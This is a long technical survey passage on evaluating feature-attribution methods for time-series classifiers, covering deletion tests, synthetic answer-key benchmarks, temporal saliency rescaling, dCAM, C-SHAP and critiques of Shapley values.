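One option is to repeat the test with several replacements for the deleted readings. Šimić and colleagues tried 23 replacements with 12 attribution methods and five network architectures, and found that none was best in every case. They recommend using a varied set, weighted by how well each replacement suits the data and the network. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) combines four replacements with a committee of separately trained classifiers. Using a committee makes the score depend less on one network's quirks, but a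 faithful explanation of that network has to include them.

The extra computation is modest. Eleven levels, two orders and six replacements take 132 runs per window, or 132,000 runs for 1,000 windows. That is less than the 155,000 runs that permutation sampling needed to explain one window in the earlier example. It is harder to decide what to do when the replacements give conflicting results. Averaging gives a single winner, but the average depends on which replacements are included. The scores in the 2025 segmentation study also differed for another reason. Papadeas and colleagues point out that InterpretTime ignores negative attributions, while the other score includes them. Such choices make the results open to manipulation. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to the settings can change the outcome, and proposes using many settings to rank methods.

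The other reply is to retrain the network, as in ROAR. The tester replaces the top-ranked readings in both the training and the test data, trains a new network, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new network has therefore been trained on data containing the replacement values. For the phone data, testing five explanation methods at five levels with five random seeds would take 125 training runs, or about 21 hours at ten minutes each. Explaining every window, at 15.5 seconds each, adds about 44 hours for each sampling method. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that evaluation can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and that different strategies still produce conflicting rankings.

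Retraining also changes what the test measures, as Turbé and colleagues object. If the original network relies only on total acceleration, a correct explanation ranks those channels first. But a new network trained without them can learn to use body acceleration and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation would fail the test.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, avoid retraining by using less abrupt replacements. In eight-lead electrocardiograms, they replaced the top-ranked 1% of readings 30 times with values interpolated from neighbouring readings, plus a little noise. This avoids large jumps but, like ShapeX's straight lines, can leave a slow trend in place.

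An engineer who has not yet trained the classifier can save work by including noisy windows in the training from the start. The network under test is then the one that goes into use, though the noise may reduce its accuracy.

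## Testing attributions against known answers

A deletion test cannot show which readings an explanation should have picked, so researchers build artificial series in which they know where the evidence is. They generate a background signal, add a pattern that differs between the classes at chosen cells, and train a classifier on the result. The answer key is a table the size of the window, with 1 for each cell where they added the pattern and 0 for the rest.

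*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that generates such data and scores attributions against the key. One score, relevance mass, is the share of the total attribution that falls on planted cells. Another, relevance rank, is the share of the *n* top-ranked cells that were planted, where *n* is the number of planted cells. If the key lists 100 cells and 60 of them are in the top 100, relevance rank is 0.6. Relevance mass can still be low if hundreds of other cells each receive a little attribution.

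### The key describes the data

The answer key lists the cells the researcher changed, but a faithful explanation identifies the cells the network uses. According to Baer, researchers usually assume that an accurate network probably relies on the planted signal if nothing else separates the classes.

Even then, the network need not use all of the planted signal. Suppose each planted cell contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted up by 1 in the positive class and down by 1 in the negative class. A single cell identifies the class 84% of the time, the average of three cells 96%, and the average of ten 99.9%. A network that reads only ten of 100 planted cells can therefore be almost perfectly accurate, and a faithful explanation of it would omit the other 90.

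The network may also use a shortcut that the researcher created by accident. Suppose the researcher adds 1 to 60 of the 150 time steps in each series of one class, adds 2 to the same number of steps in the other class, and then standardises each series separately. The untouched steps now average −0.36 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A network can use that difference to classify the series, and an explanation that correctly attributes the prediction to the untouched steps will then receive a lower score.

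*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example with a small trained network. For one cluster of data points, the ground truth derived from the data generator gave no importance to a feature, even though the network's nearest decision boundary depended on it. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this mismatch by designing the network as well as the data.

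### The benchmark of 2020

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) presents the founding benchmark for sensor-like data. Each window has 50 channels and 50 time steps. The benchmark's 70 datasets combine seven random background processes, from plain noise to periodic series, with ten designs for where the signal goes. In most designs, the researchers plant the signal by adding 1 to selected cells in one class and subtracting 1 from them in the other. These cells may form a box in the middle of the window, a box that moves between samples, a few channels over most time steps, or most channels over a few time steps.

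"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" tested ten attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and Shapley sampling, on a TCN, a transformer, an LSTM and an LSTM with attention. It reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. It also masked the top-ranked cells with new samples from the background process, which avoids the unnatural values that most deletion tests insert.

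The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every channel at those steps, whether or not the channel contained signal. The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of method, and many scores were close to those of a random ranking. The researchers also gave a TCN images of handwritten digits, with the pixels arranged in three ways. The maps were readable when the image was one channel of 784 steps, but harder to read when it was two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps.

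Ismail and colleagues do not determine the mechanism. One possibility is that a TCN's first-layer filters combine all channels, so a filter that responds at some time step passes attribution back to every channel at that step. Training seldom sets the weights of useless channels to exactly zero. In that case, some of the apparent error is faithful to the network, which does react slightly to noise in those channels.

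### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), scores time steps and channels separately. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution map for the window.
2. For each time step, set all channels at that step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the step's time relevance.
3. For each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the channel's relevance. At all other steps, channel relevance is zero.
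4. Multiply the two relevances to get each cell's score.

The table shows results for the TCN. The accuracy area is the area under the accuracy curve as masking proceeds, so a lower number means accuracy drops faster.

| Method | Middle box, precision | Middle box, accuracy area | Moving box, precision | Moving box, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 95.35 |
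| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 84.00 |

TSR improved the plain gradient on every measure, but the scores are low in absolute terms. More than 35% of cells in the normal-sized middle box carry signal, so DeepSHAP's precision of 0.344 may be no better than chance, unless the table also includes the smaller boxes. The three methods without TSR rank in opposite orders in the two middle-box columns. For example, SmoothGrad made accuracy fall fastest but had the lowest precision.

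SHAP users have less reason to adopt TSR. In their *Supplementary Material* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues say TSR clearly improved the saliency maps except with GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad, which both add random noise. The rescaled scores are also never negative and no longer sum to the output difference, so they are not Shapley values.

In step 3, the main paper's algorithm sets the whole channel to zero, while the supplement's sets only the single cell to zero. Zeroing the whole channel gives it the same relevance at every time step that passes the threshold. If the accelerometer matters only at time step 20 and the gyroscope only at time step 90, the products also highlight the accelerometer at time step 90 and the gyroscope at time step 20. A benchmark made mostly of rectangles would not reveal this error.

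Zeroing single cells avoids the false combinations but takes more computation. If a tenth of the phone window's 128 steps pass the threshold, TSR needs about 240 maps. A variant in the supplement scores each step and each channel once, which needs only 137 maps but brings back the false combinations.

The NeurIPS reviews of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) include complaints that the paper offers no guidance on choosing the threshold for its proposed method and no theory of why ordinary saliency maps fail. One reviewer also objected that most of the datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time.

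### What later tests changed

In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) generated 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets in the same style and trained convolutional networks and LSTMs on them. All the methods matched the known answers less well on the multichannel data, which supports the earlier finding. The gains from TSR mostly did not reappear. The methods scored slightly better on relevance rank without TSR, and on single-channel data TSR raised the relevance mass of the plain gradient but lowered that of GradientSHAP.

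Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*. They used the 2020 recipe to generate three datasets with 20 channels, 100 time steps and a planted box of ten channels by ten steps. Ridge regression, which adds up weighted readings and ignores their order in time, classified all three perfectly, and its weights matched the planted box almost perfectly. Serramazza and colleagues advise against using these datasets to evaluate time-series explanations, because adding a constant to fixed cells does not create a pattern in time. The objection applies less to datasets where the box moves, because fixed weights would not work as well on them.

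### SHAP and dCAM

Serramazza and colleagues used the three datasets to compare SHAP with dCAM, a method for convolutional networks that Boniol, Meftah and colleagues described in *dCAM* (2022). An ordinary class activation map (CAM) weights the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer by their importance for a class and adds them up, which gives one value per time step but no separate values for each channel. dCAM feeds the channels to the network in many different orders and uses the changes in the map to identify which channels mattered at which time steps.

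Boniol and colleagues designed one test in which the class can be identified only from two channels together. Both classes contain planted patterns in two or more channels, but two patterns occur at the same time in only one class. In an easier test, one class has two planted patterns and the other has none. The table shows results for ten channels, with ResNet or a variant of it as the classifier. The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve.

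| Method | Easier test, accuracy | Easier test, key score | Coincidence test, accuracy | Coincidence test, key score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| CAM with channels processed separately | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| dCAM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Random | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |

Processing each channel separately works very well unless the evidence lies in the timing between channels. dCAM handled both tests, but with 40 channels its ResNet classified only 58% of the coincidence data correctly. dCAM's key score then fell to 0.05, since an explanation cannot locate a signal that the network has not learned.

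The study did not include SHAP. In principle, SHAP can handle a coincidence of two patterns. If the output rises by 0.8 only when both are visible, each gets 0.4. For a window of the other class, hiding either pattern may leave the output unchanged because the two did not coincide. Both then get about zero, although an answer key that lists every planted pattern would include them.

Serramazza and colleagues did not run the coincidence test either. They explained ROCKET with SHAP in two ways. One joined all the channels end to end into a single long series, and the other trained and explained a separate classifier for each channel. dCAM explained its own version of ResNet. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

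| Background process | SHAP, separate channels | SHAP, joined channels | dCAM | Ridge weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-periodic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Autoregressive | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

A random map scored 0.05. SHAP on separate channels beat dCAM on all three datasets, but the comparison favoured SHAP because its segment boundaries matched the edges of the planted box and each channel's signal alone was enough to identify the class. On coincidence data, a classifier that receives only one channel could do no better than chance, so SHAP would have nothing useful to explain.

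The methods also explained different classifiers. On the Gaussian data, ROCKET with joined channels was 72% accurate and dCAM's network was 83% accurate, so a low score against the known answers may reflect poor learning by the classifier as much as a poor explanation.

For evidence on channels that are needed together, the paper relies on real recordings of the military press, using the heights of both shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. No single channel gave more than 60% accuracy, while ROCKET reached 83% with the channels joined. SHAP ranked the wrists and elbows highest and the hips lowest, which broadly agrees with the experts. dCAM ranked the hips first, although classifiers that used a single hip were the least accurate. In a deletion test with several classifiers, SHAP scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and a random map 0.07. But on the jump recordings, the random map scored 0.99 in the same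 test, close to SHAP's score, so the deletion scores are less convincing than the channel ranking.

### When the key and the deletion score disagree

To investigate why deletion scores differ between classes, Baer and colleagues used synthetic data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*

The researchers generated single-channel series of 150 steps of Gaussian noise and added one pattern at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same pattern, but in class 1 it had either twice the amplitude or twice the length. The four patterns and two contrasts gave eight datasets. The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime, which were at least 90% accurate with one exception, and explained the models' predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They did not test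 SHAP or a TCN.

Attributions for class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, scored better against the answer key in seven of the eight datasets, but those for class 0 scored better on the deletion test in six. For individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. The table shows results for ResNet on sine waves of different amplitude, with deleted values replaced by zeros. The researchers adjusted the answer-key score so that a random attribution map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

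| Method | Key score, weak wave | Key score, strong wave | Deletion score, weak wave | Deletion score, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

For the weak wave, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst key score. A researcher who ranked the methods by deletion on these series would choose the one whose attributions overlapped least with the planted wave.

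The correlations for single series do not show how well deletion scores rank whole methods. The paper does not test this directly, but its published scores allow a rough check. When deleted values were replaced with zeros and scores were averaged over both classes, the method with the best deletion score also had the best key score in nine of the 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with about five expected by chance. Deletion scores therefore give some information about which method best locates the planted signal, but not enough to separate methods with similar scores.

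Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really perform differently across classes, because their scores against the key also differ. But the key may be unfair to class 0. When the planted patterns differ in length between classes, a short pattern is recognisable because it stops early, and the time steps that show this lie outside the planted stretch. If Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately, the level-shift data also had the leak described above. They acknowledge that a network may rely on a few change points instead of the whole pattern, which would lower a faithful explanation's score against the key.

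*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) criticises both tests that compare explanations with known answers and tests that measure how the model responds to changed inputs. It proposes a score that needs neither.

### Taking the key from the trained network

Another solution is to change the planted parts after training and use the network's response as the known answer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) did this in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* with drawings of birds, converting each outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from the bird's centre. To measure the importance of the wings, they removed both from the drawing, converted it again, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. They did the same for the other body parts, such as the beak and the tail. The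 answers obtained this way remain valid when the classifier is poor, which was useful because theirs had an F1 score of only 0.63.

RISE, which averages the classifier's outputs over random masks, scored 0.52 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The sliding version of TSHAP scored 0.42, its ROI version 0.39 and KernelSHAP 0.007. KernelSHAP again treated every time step as a separate player, though a score that low would also result if the software had set all but about ten of its attribution values to zero.

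This answer key has its own bias, because it measures the effect of removing one part from a complete bird. If the classifier can identify the bird from either the beak or the tail alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the key assigns zero importance to both. The exact Shapley values would divide the credit between the two, and the test would mark those values as wrong.

### Models written by hand

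With a hand-written model, such as the cycle counter used to test TSHAP, the researcher knows exactly which readings enter the calculation. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) tests both a hand-written model and a trained network. The hand-written model receives 50 channels over 50 time steps. It returns the sum of the squares of certain channels at certain time steps, and zero at the other steps.

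Shapley sampling had a precision of 1.00 on this model but a recall of only 0.14. Integrated gradients, occlusion and feature permutation had almost the same scores, while the paper's own method, Dynamask, had a recall of 0.58 to 0.68. The Shapley values were probably correct despite the low recall. The model sums the squares of the relevant readings, so each one's Shapley value is its square minus the square of the background reading. With a background of zero, readings of 3 and 1 receive values of 9 and 1. The answer key marks both readings as equally relevant, but recall is averaged over many cut-offs, and the second reading's value falls below most of them. Dynamask is designed to produce values near 0 or 1, which suits a key that marks each reading only as relevant or irrelevant.

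For the trained network, the researchers generated three channels that switch between two hidden states. The second channel determines the label in one state, and the third determines it in the other. Precision fell from 0.99 on the hand-written model to 0.56 on the trained network for integrated gradients, and from 1.00 to 0.63 for occlusion. GradientSHAP, which they tested only on the trained network, had a precision of 0.49, compared with about 0.33 for a random choice.

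Training is only one possible reason for the drop, since the task also changed. The key lists one channel at each time step, but the network must also infer the current state, and the other channels and earlier readings help with that. An explanation that credits them may be right about the network and still lose precision. A similar problem could occur with Kim and Park's synthetic data, because one version includes distractor patterns that a network could learn to use, since they correlate with the signal even though they do not affect the target.

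Hand-written models are better for checking whether an explainer is implemented correctly, while trained networks are better for checking whether it still works when filters mix channels and respond to noise. If the trained network is small, the engineer can also compute exact Shapley values as a reference. Zhao and colleagues did this for a forecaster with two channels and six time steps, which has 4,096 coalitions. Their estimator placed the important readings at the same average position in time as the exact values did. Comparing estimates with exact values isolates estimation error, which a planted answer key can't do because a mismatch may come from the network instead.

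Before scoring any explanation, an engineer who plants a signal in phone data can check whether the TCN uses it. Replacing the planted cells with fresh background readings should reduce accuracy to chance, and replacing all the other cells should leave it almost unchanged. Passing both checks shows that the network relies on the planted cells as a group. It could still be using only a few of them, so the fairest way to compare attributions with the planted cells is by segment or channel.

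## What an exact Shapley value does not show

Shapley values can mislead even when an engineer has eliminated estimation error by evaluating every coalition and has chosen a background that suits the question. This is because each value averages a player's effect over many coalitions, while most questions about a sensor concern only one or two of those coalitions.

### A positive value does not give a direction

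*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives an example with a single input x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the function f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the Shapley value of x there is also 2. This output is the function's maximum, so any change in x lowers it, but a user might conclude from the positive Shapley value that raising x would raise the output. The Shapley value is correct, but it compares the output at x = 1 with the average output and doesn't show how small changes in x would affect the output.

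The size of a value can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are all zero. Hiding any input makes the expected output zero, so every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its reading. With readings of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the first reading raises the output to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it to 2.

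In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about such local questions that covers every attribution method satisfying completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

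The theorem concerns a user who has two hypotheses about what happens when one reading moves by up to δ, for example that the output rises or that it falls, and who must choose between them from the attributions alone. It makes two assumptions:

- The background includes values of that reading more than δ away from the recorded one.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either hypothesis says within δ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

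Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the hypotheses satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the lowest probability, across models, of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second hypothesis. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The proof uses only models whose output depends on a single reading. That reading's attribution is f(x) minus the model's average output on the background. Changing the function only at values more than δ from the recorded one can shift this average enough to produce any attribution. A function that rises near the recorded value can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

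This is a worst-case result, so it does not measure how often the attributions of a trained TCN would mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about more typical cases. For the functions axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable background, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. The tasks included telling whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

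SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The SHAP values in these experiments were estimates, so sampling error may explain part of SHAP's poor results. None of the datasets contained time series.

### Asking the network directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, then n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

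1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report an effect that does not exist. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, the paper puts the cost at roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. Blind search is therefore hopeless for 1,152 cells, and L is seldom known for a TCN.

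Testing one specific change takes much less computation. To learn whether slightly weaker rotation would alter a prediction of "walking upstairs", an engineer can multiply the gyroscope channels by 21 factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and run the classifier 21 times. The result applies only to that change, and it is informative about real movement only if the altered window could be a real recording.

### Irrelevant inputs with the largest values

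*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant input also never belongs to a minimal set of inputs that can be changed to alter the prediction.

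One of their examples has four yes/no inputs, which could be a master switch and three valves in an industrial plant. An alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one valve is closed. Suppose the switch is on and all three valves are open, so there is no alarm. The open valves guarantee this result by themselves, so the switch is irrelevant. Closing any one valve would trigger the alarm, but changing the switch would not help trigger it. If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 0.17 for the switch and −0.12 for each valve, so the irrelevant input has the largest absolute value.

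The 0.17 does reflect a real association between the switch and the alarm. When nothing else is known, learning that the switch is on doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. But this does not help an operator who wants to know why there is no alarm now.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four up, but not that they are common. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no inputs, their lower bound guarantees only one in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one, although they describe the bound as loose. They later extended the argument to inputs with more than two values and to several classes in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), and published a journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024).

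### Changing the value of a coalition

The critics themselves have given the most developed reply. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the problem only to the coalition value v and kept Shapley's formula. Their new v(S) is 1 if the visible inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that an input's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. In the alarm example, only coalitions that contain all three valves have a value of 1, so each valve gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0.

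This answers the objection about irrelevant inputs, but it is hard to apply to a deep classifier. Checking a guarantee means searching every possible way to fill the hidden cells, whereas ordinary SHAP averages over perhaps 100. The computation is NP-hard even for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. Small, carefully chosen disturbances can also make many networks misclassify, so a guarantee might require almost every cell to be visible, which would make the resulting map nearly uniform. The new values are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class.

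Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation. It runs ordinary SHAP on a different output, which is 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 if it changes. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the new version did so for none. However, the new version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error. The alarm's output is already yes or no, so the new output only reverses the signs of the Shapley values, and the switch still has the largest one.

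*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* gives a more practical reply. It criticises "explainability perfectionism" and accepts such objections mainly as guidance for future research. This defence is reasonable when an attribution only suggests which sensor to inspect first, but weaker when the engineer has a specific question that 21 runs of the classifier would answer. On either reply, a Shapley value is still an average, which matters most when sensors duplicate each other.

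### Two vibration sensors on one bearing

Suppose a pump bearing has two vibration sensors, and the network outputs 1 if either of them shows a fault and 0 otherwise. Both show one now. As with "1 OR 1", the sensors share the credit equally, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Hiding one sensor changes nothing, and hiding both removes the alarm. Three very different networks give the same Shapley values:

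| How the network reacts | Shapley value of each sensor | Drop if one is hidden | Drop if both are hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each sensor adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both sensors are needed | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes marginal Shapley values as showing how the prediction would change if one feature were forced to its baseline value. In this table, that description is correct only for the middle row. The Shapley values in the first and last rows also stay at 1/2 under the coalition value that Létoffé and colleagues propose.

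As in the earlier game with two sensors, each Shapley value averages the rise when only that sensor is revealed, which measures sufficiency, and the drop when only that sensor is hidden, which measures necessity. These are 1 and 0 in the top row, and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. In a related result, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves that searching for a small set of features that scores well on both is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on a Shapley value in a two-player game. Reporting the two amounts separately would show the engineer which sensor can be spared.

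The last column of the table shows the Shapley interaction value, which applies the same averaging to pairs. For players i and j it is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither player. The second bracket is what the two add together beyond what they add separately. For the redundant sensors it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value indicates that the players overlap, and a positive one that they reinforce each other.

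Pairwise interactions do not always show the full pattern. If any one of three sensors is enough to raise the alarm, each sensor gets 1/3 and each pair has an interaction of −1/2, but the engineer can remove two of the three without losing the alarm. Publishing the coalition values themselves is clearer for a handful of sensors, while the 435 pairwise interactions are a more manageable summary for 30 segments.

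An interaction also depends on the output scale. Suppose the log-odds of a fault are −2 with neither sensor visible, and each sensor adds 4. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but the probabilities are 0.12 with neither sensor, 0.88 with one and almost 1 with both, so the interaction in probability is −0.64. If the alarm threshold is a probability of 0.8, either sensor alone is enough to trigger the alarm, as the negative interaction suggests.

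Redundancy can change the values of other players too. Suppose a temperature channel and a vibration channel each raise the output by 0.6 alone and by 0.9 together, so each gets 0.45. Kumar and colleagues show the effect of adding an exact copy of one channel as a third player under conditional replacement. In this example, a copy of the vibration channel lowers the temperature channel's value to 0.40 and leaves the two vibration channels with 0.25 each, even if the network ignores the copy. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that the exact values of two almost identical inputs need not become equal as their correlation approaches 1.

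The most relevant test for a decision about hardware imitates the loss of the sensor. If a dead sensor transmits zeros, the engineer should fill its channel with zeros, even if another background is better for explaining predictions.

### Evidence that has no single position

A map over time steps works well for a jolt, which happens at a particular moment, but badly for a trend, which is a relation between readings. Suppose a pressure rises steadily from 1.0 to 1.4 during a window, and the model returns the slope of the best-fitting straight line. If the background is the mean, 1.2, the exact Shapley values are largest at the two ends of the window. The first and last tenths each get about 24% of the total, and the middle fifth gets less than 1%. A reader could easily conclude that something happened at the start and again at the end.

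Exact Shapley values can fail to show whether a network depends on the order of events. Suppose one network recognises standing up by a forward lean followed by an upward push, and another needs both movements in either order. In a recording where the lean comes first, hiding readings can remove a movement but can't swap the two, provided neither movement occurs in the background. The networks then give the same output for every coalition, so their Shapley values are identical. Swapping the two segments and running both networks again would reveal the difference.

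Even a well-located attribution peak can be ambiguous. Arends and colleagues point out that when an explanation highlights the T-wave, the part of a heartbeat recording produced as the ventricles recover, the relevant feature could be the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave.

### C-SHAP: trends and amplitudes as players

Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, make such patterns the players. Their main decomposition writes a signal as

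signal = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency).

Trend is a fitted straight line, bias is the average level, and scale is the largest amplitude of what remains. Variance describes how the amplitude of the fast oscillations changes over time. To hide a component, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training window and rebuilds the signal. Six components give 64 coalitions, so C-SHAP can compute exact Shapley values with 100 background windows in 6,400 runs. The decomposition must be reversible, because otherwise the window with every component visible would differ from the recorded one. A second version avoids this requirement by training a new network that takes the components as separate channels, so it cannot explain an existing network.

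Jutte and colleagues tested C-SHAP on two recurrent networks, each with one input channel. The first used an accelerometer above the right knee to distinguish standing, walking, sitting and lying, with about 76% accuracy. Bias and scale mattered most, which makes sense because posture changes the sensor's angle to gravity and walking produces larger movements. The second predicted the remaining life of a simulated jet engine from the pressure at the compressor outlet. C-SHAP found that the trend mattered most for this network, while KernelSHAP divided the credit for one prediction into small amounts across the time steps.

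These results are plausible, but Jutte and colleagues judged them by intuition and did not test whether they were faithful. The explanation also depends on the decomposition. For one activity window, scale ranked first under the custom decomposition, whereas under a wavelet decomposition the smooth approximation of the signal ranked first and the fast oscillation received little credit. The researchers chose the settings by visual inspection and call for user studies.

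Replacing components can also create unrealistic signals. C-SHAP divides by the scale before extracting the oscillations, so sensor noise from a person sitting still becomes as large as the signal from a footstep. If a coalition combines that noise with the scale of a walking window, the result looks like violent shaking, which appears in neither original window. Some of the credit assigned to scale may come from the network's response to such combinations.

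### Frequency bands as players

Frequency-domain attribution is a simpler way to handle rhythms. A Fourier transform splits the window into oscillations, and each frequency band becomes a player. To hide a band, the method removes it or replaces it with the same band from a background window, then converts the result back into a signal for the classifier. Jutte and colleagues cite such methods by Herwig and Borghesani (2023) and by Brüsch and colleagues (2025).

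For the phone window, the frequencies are 0.39 Hz apart and reach 25 Hz. Grouping them into eight bands would give only 256 coalitions. If the network recognises walking by a rhythm of two steps a second, the band around 2 Hz can get most of the credit, whereas a time map would spread that credit over the whole window.

A frequency map, by contrast, does not show when a sharp jolt happened. The jolt contains a wide range of frequencies, so its credit is spread over many bands. Removing one of those bands also leaves ripples before and after the jolt. Wavelets keep some information about both time and frequency, but with less precision in each.

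The frequency band with the most credit also does not always contain the rate of the underlying event. If a worn bearing makes a 3,000 Hz vibration swell and fade 100 times a second, the signal's energy lies at 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100 Hz. To attribute the prediction to the 100 Hz rhythm, an engineer has to make the changing amplitude a player, as C-SHAP does with variance.

### What the network used, what would change it, and what caused the fault

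Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. A common source of confusion is that "the alarm was due to this sensor" can mean three different things.

Suppose sensor A picks up vibration from both a worn bearing and the floor, while sensor B picks up only the floor vibration. The network subtracts B from A, which leaves the bearing vibration. If the bearing contributes 1 and the floor contributes 2, A reads 3, B reads 2 and the output is 1. With a background of zeros, the exact Shapley values are 3 for A and −2 for B.

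- **What the network used:** It used both sensors, and the attributions show this correctly.
- **What would change its output:** Setting B to zero would raise the output to 3. But switching off the machine that shakes the floor would lower both readings by 2 and leave the output at 1. Editing a channel is not the same as acting on the plant.
- **What caused the fault:** The bearing wore out. The floor had nothing to do with it, although B has a large attribution.

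Statisticians call an input like B a suppressor because it has no association with the fault but improves the prediction by cancelling noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, SHAP and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero importance. The network would be less accurate without B, so giving B importance is a mistake only if the user reads the attribution as evidence about the bearing.

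Equally good networks can produce different attributions, which is another reason not to read attributions as causes. Arends and colleagues trained electrocardiogram classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. All performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The patients' hearts were the same, so the differences must come from the networks or the attribution methods. To find out what caused a fault, an engineer has to inspect the bearing or change something on the machine and measure the result.
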